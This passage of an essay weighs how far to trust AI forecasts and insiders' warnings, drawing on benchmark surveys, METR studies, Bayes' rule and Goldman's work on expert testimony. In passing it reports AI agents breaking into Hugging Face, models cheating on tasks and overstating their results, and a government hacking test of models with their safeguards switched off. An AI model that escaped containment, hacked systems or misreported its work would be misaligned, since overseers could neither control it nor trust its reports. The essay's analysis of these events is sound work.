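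Within that group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next twelve months about as well as those who expected it later, so someone's long-range forecast wasn't much of a guide to their short-range accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows a similarly weak link between the two kinds of forecast. In April and May 2026, its expert panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The same experts' median date for AGI was 2050.

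### Three alarms

Particular warnings are harder to score than benchmark forecasts, because a warning may contain several claims and often gives no date.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for spam, impersonation and fake news. Headlines described a model "too dangerous to release", but OpenAI had written of its choice to withhold the model that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People later used better language models for spam and fraud on a large scale.

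Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He was making a claim about an existing system, though about whether it had feelings rather than what it could do. His evidence was a set of conversations that he had edited together. In one, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model trained on human writing would probably agree whether or not it felt anything. Google said its reviewers had found no support for the claim, and fired him the next month. There is no agreed test for sentience, so we can't strictly say Lemoine was wrong, but he gave people very little reason to think he was right, and working at Google hadn't kept him from being fooled.

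The pause letter of March 2023 made all four kinds of claim, and some have held up better than others. It said AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", which overstated GPT-4's abilities. That model did well in professional exams but couldn't do most office jobs unsupervised. The letter's claim about speed has held up very well. Its claim that the makers couldn't reliably control their systems looks stronger since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although LeCun would say that only shows bad engineering. On policy, the letter called for a six-month pause. The companies announced none, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't make the letter a failed prediction, because it hadn't predicted a catastrophe by any date.

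### Unneeded precautions and false predictions

The lack of serious misuse after GPT-2's release doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to delay it, though the case is often cited as a false alarm by AI researchers. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 5% and thought that waiting nine months would do it little harm. The delay would then have been sensible, even though OpenAI would have thought it 95% likely that nothing bad would happen without it. The delay may also have helped by giving people time to build tools for detecting machine-written text, and we can't know what would have happened otherwise.

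This defence should weaken as more alarms come to nothing. If companies raised fifty separate alarms, each with a supposed 5% chance of coming true, the probability that none would come true is 0.95^50, or about 8%. After fifty such outcomes, we could reasonably suspect that the real risks had been smaller than 5%. We can learn almost nothing from one case, and the three alarms above were about different things. When they take a precaution, researchers who want credit for it could help by giving a numerical forecast and a date, as Steinhardt's forecasters had to.

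A deadline doesn't help much in judging a forecast until it arrives. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction runs to September 2036. Survival past that date wouldn't prove him wrong, just as a dry day doesn't disprove a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. Nobody could ever score an extinction forecast as a hit, so every deadline that people live to check will look like a false alarm, even if the risk was large and humanity was lucky.

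### Being right about speed and being right about danger

Recent forecasters have more often predicted too little progress in AI capabilities than too much, by a wide margin in mathematics. They have been more accurate when they extended existing trends by a year, while company leaders have tended to predict somewhat more progress than occurred. The last five years give us a fairly good reason to take researchers seriously when they say that progress is faster than most people think.

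The persuasion tournament was partly designed to test whether the people who best predicted AI's progress also agreed about its dangers. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risks. A connection could still turn up, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI and the next batch won't have answers until 2030.

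Some people named signs of danger in advance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have said there was no need to panic until AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or AI solved a Millennium problem. Both have now happened, and he is impatient with people who respond by inventing a new test. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Yudkowsky also called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

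Aaronson is right that a sceptic who sets a test should change their mind when AI passes it. But the tests relied on guesses about which abilities AI would gain together. People assumed that a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could do nearly everything else, but Williams points out that it might still struggle to plan a wedding. The agents' escape is better evidence of danger than the proof is, because a system did something harmful that nobody had asked for.

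One result from Steinhardt's first contest bears more directly on danger. Models improved faster than forecasters expected on MATH, MMLU and a video benchmark, but slower than expected on the fourth, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them. Someone who fears that AI's abilities will improve faster than its safety would have predicted this pattern, though the evidence that reliability lagged comes from a single benchmark over a single year.

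## Do company insiders see something that outsiders cannot check?

Outside forecasters may have underestimated AI's progress partly because they had never used the newest models. Staff at frontier AI companies can work with a model for months before its release, and they also see unpublished tests and failed experiments. If this gives them a truer picture of how fast AI is improving, their warnings deserve more weight than the same warnings from anyone else. But outsiders can't check the evidence, and people sometimes misjudge even what they see firsthand.

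### What insiders see first

OpenAI's chief scientist has described one occasion when insiders saw evidence of progress more than a year before the public did. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced results that convinced him OpenAI could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes. OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. Outsiders who dismissed the excitement at OpenAI before then did not have the most important evidence.

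But Pachocki told this story three years later, about an idea that had worked. Researchers there have presumably also been excited by results that led nowhere, but people rarely write essays about those.

His main claim also depends on evidence he doesn't show. "Based on internal results", he has "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He expects the next few years to bring jumps in capability at least as large as the recent ones. He doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. But OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, because he believes it can't stay at the frontier otherwise.

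A companion piece, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), contains some of the company's data. By mid-August, the median researcher by use of AI agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Like the 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, these figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that runs all night and finds nothing adds as much to them as one that makes a discovery.

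OpenAI was fairly open about this, and said it expected overall progress to be slower than the growth in its usage figures. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. An AI model judged whether the agents had succeeded, so even the success rates depend on how accurately it judged.

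### Who supplied the figures

Three weeks later, Pachocki, Hinton, Bengio and 19 others published their white paper on the intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

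Chan and colleagues took both figures from Anthropic's own publications. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, co-wrote both the publication containing the first figure and the white paper that cites it. The white paper also cites Pachocki's essay. Hinton and Bengio, two eminent scientists, found the figures worth repeating, but neither had measured anything at Anthropic.

The figures could still be right. A slightly generous definition wouldn't explain a rise from 1% to 26% in five months, provided that Anthropic used the same definition throughout. But someone had to decide what counts as a piece of work and how much supervision is "high-level", and readers can't tell how an outsider would have classified the same projects.

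Chan and colleagues also give evidence on the other side. AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### A number that only the companies can pin down

Whether automated research would lead to an intelligence explosion depends heavily on a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, each doubling of research effort produces r doublings in the quality of AI software. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling the quality of the software in effect doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling in quality then takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, the workforce grows too slowly to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find, and progress slows.

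The paper relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen if AI took over all the research and their average figures continued to hold. The first doubling of software quality would take about 4.5 months, as it does now, and each later one about 76% as long as the one before, so the second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today.

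The three estimates are very uncertain, though. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would fizzle out. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by counting authors on published papers. Their data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may make research effort look more productive than it was.

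A better estimate would require data on how companies divide their research budgets between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. That data is mostly available only inside the companies, so someone who manages a research budget at OpenAI may well know more about this question than Hinton does.

### Sixteen programmers and a coin flip

People who see evidence first can still misread it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, showed this in a randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could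 use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

| Effect of AI on the time a task takes | Change |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before starting | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
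| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would take an hour without AI, the typical programmer would believe that AI had saved 12 minutes when it had added 11. The machine learning experts, some of whom worked at frontier AI companies, were further off than the programmers.

This was a hard setting for AI. The projects were large and had strict standards, the programmers knew the projects thoroughly, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues cautioned that AI might be useful in other settings and that later models might help even in this one.

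Later models probably did speed programmers up. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for programmers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out no effect. METR thought that AI was probably speeding people up, and that the gain could be much larger among the programmers and tasks missing from the experiment. By late 2026 the first trial is poor evidence that AI slows programmers down, but it is much better evidence that they can't feel whether it does.

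People went on reporting large gains. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the programmers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI at about that time. This is a reason for caution but not a contradiction, because the two groups were different people doing different work, and value isn't the same as speed.

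Anthropic has used similar impressions to assess the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions unreliably. The same objections would apply to a staff survey with reassuring results.

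Even an accurate count of code can give the wrong impression of how much faster research is going. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a large increase in code need not mean an equally large increase in the speed of research, although some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose that a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, she finishes the day's work in 4.4 hours, so she works about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double her speed. She may use the spare time to test many more ideas in code, and she will then produce far more code even if she finds good ideas about as often as before.

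### The view from code and mathematics

Researchers at AI companies also spend much of their time on the kinds of work that AI does best. Companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most programs and many mathematical problems, but less well when success is hard to define or takes years to appear. An engineer at Anthropic who has watched AI take over most of the company's coding in under two years has seen a more dramatic change than most of the economy has, and may too easily assume that a hospital or a law firm is about to go through the same thing.

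In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

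METR has found some evidence of the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Pachocki largely agrees about the chasm. He wrote in his essay that current methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and that OpenAI spends a lot of time trying to understand how abilities carry over from one area to another. So at least some insiders know about the bias, though their knowing about it doesn't remove it.

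How much the bias matters depends on how much of AI research can be checked automatically. Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research before most other work because it is done on computers and has many clear measures of success. For example, researchers can measure whether a change to a training method improves a model's score. If most AI research is like that, researchers are well placed to predict recursive self-improvement, even if they know little about other fields, such as hospital work. But someone also has to choose which ideas deserve a month of scarce computing power, and nobody can check that choice automatically. The failed evaluation designs suggest that such choices are still difficult for AI, and OpenAI's agents were doing very little of the planning.

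### What the measurements say about the warnings

METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. People outside Amodei's company could therefore measure the progress he was describing when he wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast".

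METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that AI can do anything a person can do in 27 hours. Progress in other fields has followed similar exponential trends, but from very different starting points. The human times are also for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, rather than someone who already knows it well. The programmers in METR's trial knew their projects very well, which may partly explain why AI slowed them down despite looking so capable on tests.

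Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested something closer to recursive self-improvement in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. Both could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent such a method.

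This is only one method, and stronger models may already exist inside the companies. But a model that could take over AI research should have managed more than 15%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. If researchers inside the companies often read reports like these from their own agents, they could come to think the work is going somewhat better than it is.

The results on hacking support the insiders much more strongly. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because of preliminary evidence that it might have "critical" hacking abilities, a category in the company's own safety rules. The public had no independent evidence of this at the time. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human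 help, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. But the institute had not planted any weakness for them to find, and it concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "critical" rating. Outsiders needed almost four months to confirm that the insiders were right.

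Mathematics is an even clearer case, because a proof can be checked without the model that found it. In September, when insiders were saying that their unreleased models were far better than the public ones, a sceptic could reasonably ask to see something those models had done. Alpöge's Riemann proof in November provided an example, because he had found it with an unreleased Claude model and mathematicians could go through it line by line. The proof shows ability only in work that can be checked, but it did support the claim that Anthropic had a model with remarkable abilities the public hadn't seen.

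### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026 is the closest that outsiders have come to seeing what insiders see. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

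*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Including unreleased models made a real difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but that this view fails once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also reports that the result surprised METR's team, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. If METR is right, well-informed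 outsiders had underestimated the speed-up, and those who kept saying that progress was accelerating were at least partly right.

Anthropic described the speed-up more mildly in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report from August. In the public version, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but few readers would have guessed that it was so close to two.

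This fits poorly with the theory that companies exaggerate AI's power to impress investors, since a company preparing to sell shares chose the less impressive description. It may have had another motive. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

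Readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the details could help other AI developers. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and METR discloses on its website that several other AI companies have also given it access. METR therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with these companies, though it was blunt about the redactions.

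Access to the hidden evidence did not settle everything. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. An insider who speaks with complete confidence about the coming year is probably claiming more than the evidence supports.

### What outsiders can check, and when

| When outsiders can check | Insider claim | What would settle it |
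|---|---|---|
| Now | Astra may have critical hacking abilities (OpenAI) | Independent tests, such as the UK institute's |
| Now | A Claude model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge) | The proof, plus a record of the search to show how much the model did |
| Later | OpenAI will create an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI) | A definition fixed in advance, and an outside judge |
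| Later | AI may automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028 (Chan and colleagues) | Measurements of task length |
| Only with access | AI does 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision (Anthropic) | The definitions, and a sample of the work for auditors to classify |
| Only with access | Progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (Pachocki) | The "internal results" behind his expectation |
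| Only with access | The strongest internal models are hard to control (unnamed sources, in Mills's November report) | Tests of those models by outsiders |

A deadline helps outsiders check a company's claim only if someone other than the company judges whether it met the target. OpenAI had promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded, "according to our measurements". It may have succeeded, but OpenAI set the target, defined "research intern" and judged the result itself.

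Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of figures, including how much of their research AI does, how quickly their training methods are becoming more efficient and how they divide their research spending. The spending figures would help to estimate r. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Companies would also report incidents, which seem to be common. Olson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had taken actions that outside evaluators would consider problematic, mostly without any known harm. OpenAI has said that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

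Even without a law, companies could randomly assign some internal projects to teams with weaker AI tools and compare the results. This would be more informative than asking staff how much faster they feel. It would take up some research time, and METR's experience suggests that people who rely on AI may not want to take part.

Anthropic's reason for its redactions also gets weaker with time, because a training secret that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year. The company could agree to publish the redacted evidence on a fixed date, so that people could at least check later whether METR had read it correctly. Kelsey Piper, who exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be quicker.

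## How much should a warning change your mind?

Unless Congress issues that subpoena, readers will have to decide how far to believe people whose evidence they can't see. Probability theory's standard rule for weighing such testimony requires asking how likely the same warning would have been if it were false, a question most arguments about AI warnings leave out.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The rule is:

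odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is twice as likely when the claim is true doubles the odds of the claim. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI company has a model far beyond its public ones. An employee then warns that it does. The reader estimates that the employee would give this warning with probability 0.6 if the model existed and 0.3 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86, and the reader should now put the probability at about 46%.

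Now suppose staff at this company are alarmed most of the time, and the employee would have given the warning with probability 0.55 even without such a model. The ratio falls to 1.09, and the reader should raise their estimate only to about 32%. The employee could be just as sincere and use the same words.

| Illustrative evidence | Probability if the model exists | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, from 30% |
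|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 46% |
| One warning, where staff warn almost regardless | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 32% |
| Two independent warnings | 0.36 | 0.09 | 4 | 63% |
| One warning that two news sites report | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 46% |
| The employee says nothing | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 20% |

The accusation that warnings are marketing belongs in the third column, because a company that profits from alarm would issue warnings whether or not it had anything alarming to report. But Alexander's reply, that experts with no company ties are just as worried as insiders, belongs there too. If people who have never seen an unreleased model are just as worried, then insiders would probably be worried even without secret results, so we can infer less from their worry about what those results are.

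Two readers can respond correctly to the same warning and still disagree because they started from different beliefs. A likelihood ratio of 2 moves one from 5% to about 10% and the other from 80% to about 89%.

### When a second warning counts

A second warning of the same strength doubles the odds again and takes the reader to about 63%, provided it is fully independent of the first. Two warnings are independent if, once we take as given whether the claim is true, hearing one doesn't make the other any more likely. Reliable people will still often agree, because they are both right. A news site's reprint of an agency story is not independent at all. The site would have run the story whether or not the warning was true, so the ratio for the reprint is 1.

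Most pairs of warnings fall in between. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and the researcher Thomas Larsen wrote *AI 2027* together. If all three expect rapid progress, that is more evidence than one opinion but much less than three independent ones.

Statisticians have a formula for a simple version of this problem. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors are of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. Averaging the estimates cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones. The variance of the average, a measure of its likely error, is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single estimate. With m independent people it would be 1/m times as large. If we set these equal and solve for m, the group turns out to be worth this many independent people:

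n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The July 2026 statement had 1,171 signers. If r were 0.1, they would count as 1,171/118, or about 10. The first hundred would count as 9.2, so the other 1,071 would add less than one person's worth of evidence. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so a crowd with a correlation of 0.1 can never count as more than 10.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated these limits and found that they "tend to be remarkably low". According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, the extra value of each new expert often becomes negligible, though experts agree much more in some fields than in others.

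Nobody knows the right value of r for AI staff, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.01 the signers would count as 92 people, and at 0.5 as two. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, studied experts whose forecasts could be checked and found that each expert's accuracy was only "modestly dependent" on the others'. People who work in the same building and see the same internal results are probably more dependent. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) notes that when people can see each other's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the group can become less accurate. Late signers of the July statement could see who had already signed.

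The formula also assumes that the estimates are right on average and that every pair is equally correlated. The statement doesn't fit these assumptions well. A signature isn't a numerical estimate, two colleagues at Anthropic have more in common with each other than with someone at Meta, and people who disagreed with the text didn't sign it. So the figure of 10 illustrates how little a large crowd can add, but doesn't measure this one.

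Treating the signers as ten independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would be a mistake for the same reason. It would take a reader from 30% to 99.8%. Shared mistakes limit yes-or-no testimony differently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the whole industry would be alarmed even if the claim were false, because its members read the same essays and hire people who think as they do. No matter how many of them warn us, the combined likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1/0.2, or 5, so a reader who started at 30% should go no higher than 68%.

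### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson can't judge. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of their competence (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

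Arguments are less useful than they seem, because they usually depend on premises that only an expert can check. Goldman thought a layperson could still learn from watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, the first probably knows more. He warned that a quick, smooth delivery is much weaker evidence of expertise, since coached witnesses and practised debaters have it too.

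Credentials don't help at all with the best-known disagreement about AI, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the same prize.

To show that interests matter, Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to study, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. He was more worried about a bias that affects an entire field, because checking whether other experts agree won't reveal it. A research community that competes for money may habitually overstate its results to outsiders. This is a more plausible worry about AI research than a secret marketing plan, and it applies to universities as well as companies.

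Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople can use them even if they couldn't judge an expert's claims when they were made, because many claims become easy to check later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, the UK institute confirmed OpenAI's August claim about its model's hacking abilities by testing the model in December. But one confirmed claim is a short track record, and it is OpenAI's, so it gives little reason to believe a researcher at another company who makes a claim about something else.

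Goldman argued that extra experts can add no evidence, even if each of them is reliable. In his extreme case, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so once we know the guru's opinion, we learn nothing more from a thousand followers. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if that person is just as likely to agree with him when he is wrong as when he is right. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In terms of Bayes' rule, the reflector's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

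A second expert can avoid this by reaching the conclusion from separate evidence, such as another experiment, or by examining the first expert's reasons critically enough that they would have rejected bad ones. Scientists criticise each other, so Goldman expected them to be at least partly independent. He thought a small group of reliable, independent experts could outweigh a larger group that lacked those qualities, and said he wouldn't side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

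### Can people who rely on each other still add weight?

Other philosophers have disputed Goldman's view of dependent experts. In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady accepted that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argued that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. In 2013 Jennifer Lackey went further and rejected the idea that dependent opinions have no weight. Someone who relies on another person's view may first have checked that the person is trustworthy, and that check is evidence too.

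Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, defends something close to Goldman's view against Lackey with a story about a logic exam. Chad copies Beth's answer. If he copies blindly, we could have predicted his answer from hers, so the two answers count as one piece of evidence. If he double-checks what he copies and has a 50% chance of catching any mistake, we couldn't have been certain he would agree, so his agreement adds some evidence. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. Chad will agree with her every time she is right and half the time she is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. His agreement therefore raises the probability that the answer is correct from 83% to 91%.

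Hinton and Bengio's endorsement of the white paper on the intelligence explosion makes the paper more credible to the extent that they would have caught an error. They are more likely to have caught one in the paper's arguments than in the figures it takes from Anthropic.

Barnett also shows that people's judgments can be dependent even if the people have never met. He imagines that millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way the birds strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody can misapply. If all of them say that a particular chicken is male, the probability that it is male is still only 90%. AI researchers who extrapolate from the same public graph of benchmark scores are in a similar position.

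Barnett thinks it matters most whether we could have predicted the agreement in advance, and readers can ask something similar about any warning. Before reading a new statement by a safety researcher at Anthropic, a reader could estimate how likely it is to express alarm. If the estimate is 95%, then by Bayes' rule the alarm can raise a belief from 30% to at most 32% (0.3/0.95). A statement from the same researcher that the danger had passed would be far more informative.

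Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that independence alone doesn't make a group reliable. Experts who influence each other are more likely to agree, but they may agree more often on truths as well as errors, and no purely formal proof can show which effect is larger. Colleagues at an AI company who argue over the same results every day may well talk each other out of mistakes. Wright thinks independence is valuable because people with different viewpoints notice different errors. If so, after several Anthropic researchers have said they are worried, an economist or security expert who examined their reasons and became worried too would add more evidence than another worried colleague.

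*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether tests like Goldman's can reliably give laypeople a better-justified view. That pessimism may be justified when the question is which of two eminent scientists is right. But a reader needs no expertise to notice that two news stories have the same source, and noticing this will at least keep them from counting one warning twice.

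### Resignations and admissions

Coxon and Kokotajlo each risked a lot of money to speak freely, which makes it hard to believe they were lying. To see how much more we should believe their claims as a result, suppose there is an even chance that a speaker is honest. An honest speaker would give the warning with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. A dishonest one would give it with probability 0.6 in either case. Before we know which kind of speaker we have, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so if we thought the claim was 30% likely, the warning should raise that to 39%. If a costly resignation then convinces us that the speaker is honest, the ratio becomes 3 and the 39% should rise to 56%.

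Further sacrifice can't raise our estimate above 56%, because all the remaining doubt is about the honest speaker's judgement, and giving up ten times as much money wouldn't make someone a better forecaster.

Making a sacrifice for a view isn't a perfect sign of honesty, either. *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* (Bennington, 2020), a dissertation about experts who change their minds, uses the example of the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, whom colleagues criticised for suggesting that an alien craft might be in our solar system. Bennington argues that an expert who is willing to suffer for a view may have good evidence for it, but that people sometimes go beyond their evidence because they enjoy attention. Someone who resigns and gets onto television gives up a job but gains publicity. I would still expect few people to give up a fortune for publicity.

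A statement against interest is one that hurts the speaker if people believe it. In the cancer study, company-sponsored reports rarely reached unfavourable conclusions, so readers had good reason to take seriously the ones that did. OpenAI's admission that over half of its agents' successful long tasks needed human help is similar, because a company that wanted to look as advanced as possible had no reason to invent it.

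It is harder to tell whether a warning about a company's own model goes against its interest, because the two sides of the marketing argument disagree about this. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is more clearly against Anthropic's interest, because lacking a plan does not make the company look good.

### Unnamed sources, shock and silence

Anonymity removes most of Goldman's evidence. Readers can't look up an unnamed source's credentials, interests or track record, so they have to rely on the reporter's judgement of all three. They also can't tell whether two anonymous quotations come from the same person. Suppose two newspapers each quote "a senior researcher" giving the warning from the first example, and there is an even chance that both are quoting the same person. The second quotation then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8/0.65,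 or about 1.2, which raises the reader's probability from 46% to 51%. A source known to be a different person would raise it to 63%.

Several people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that they were shocked. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that even after three years of evaluating AI's capabilities, "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan said she was surprised "again and again", however often she updated her predictions.

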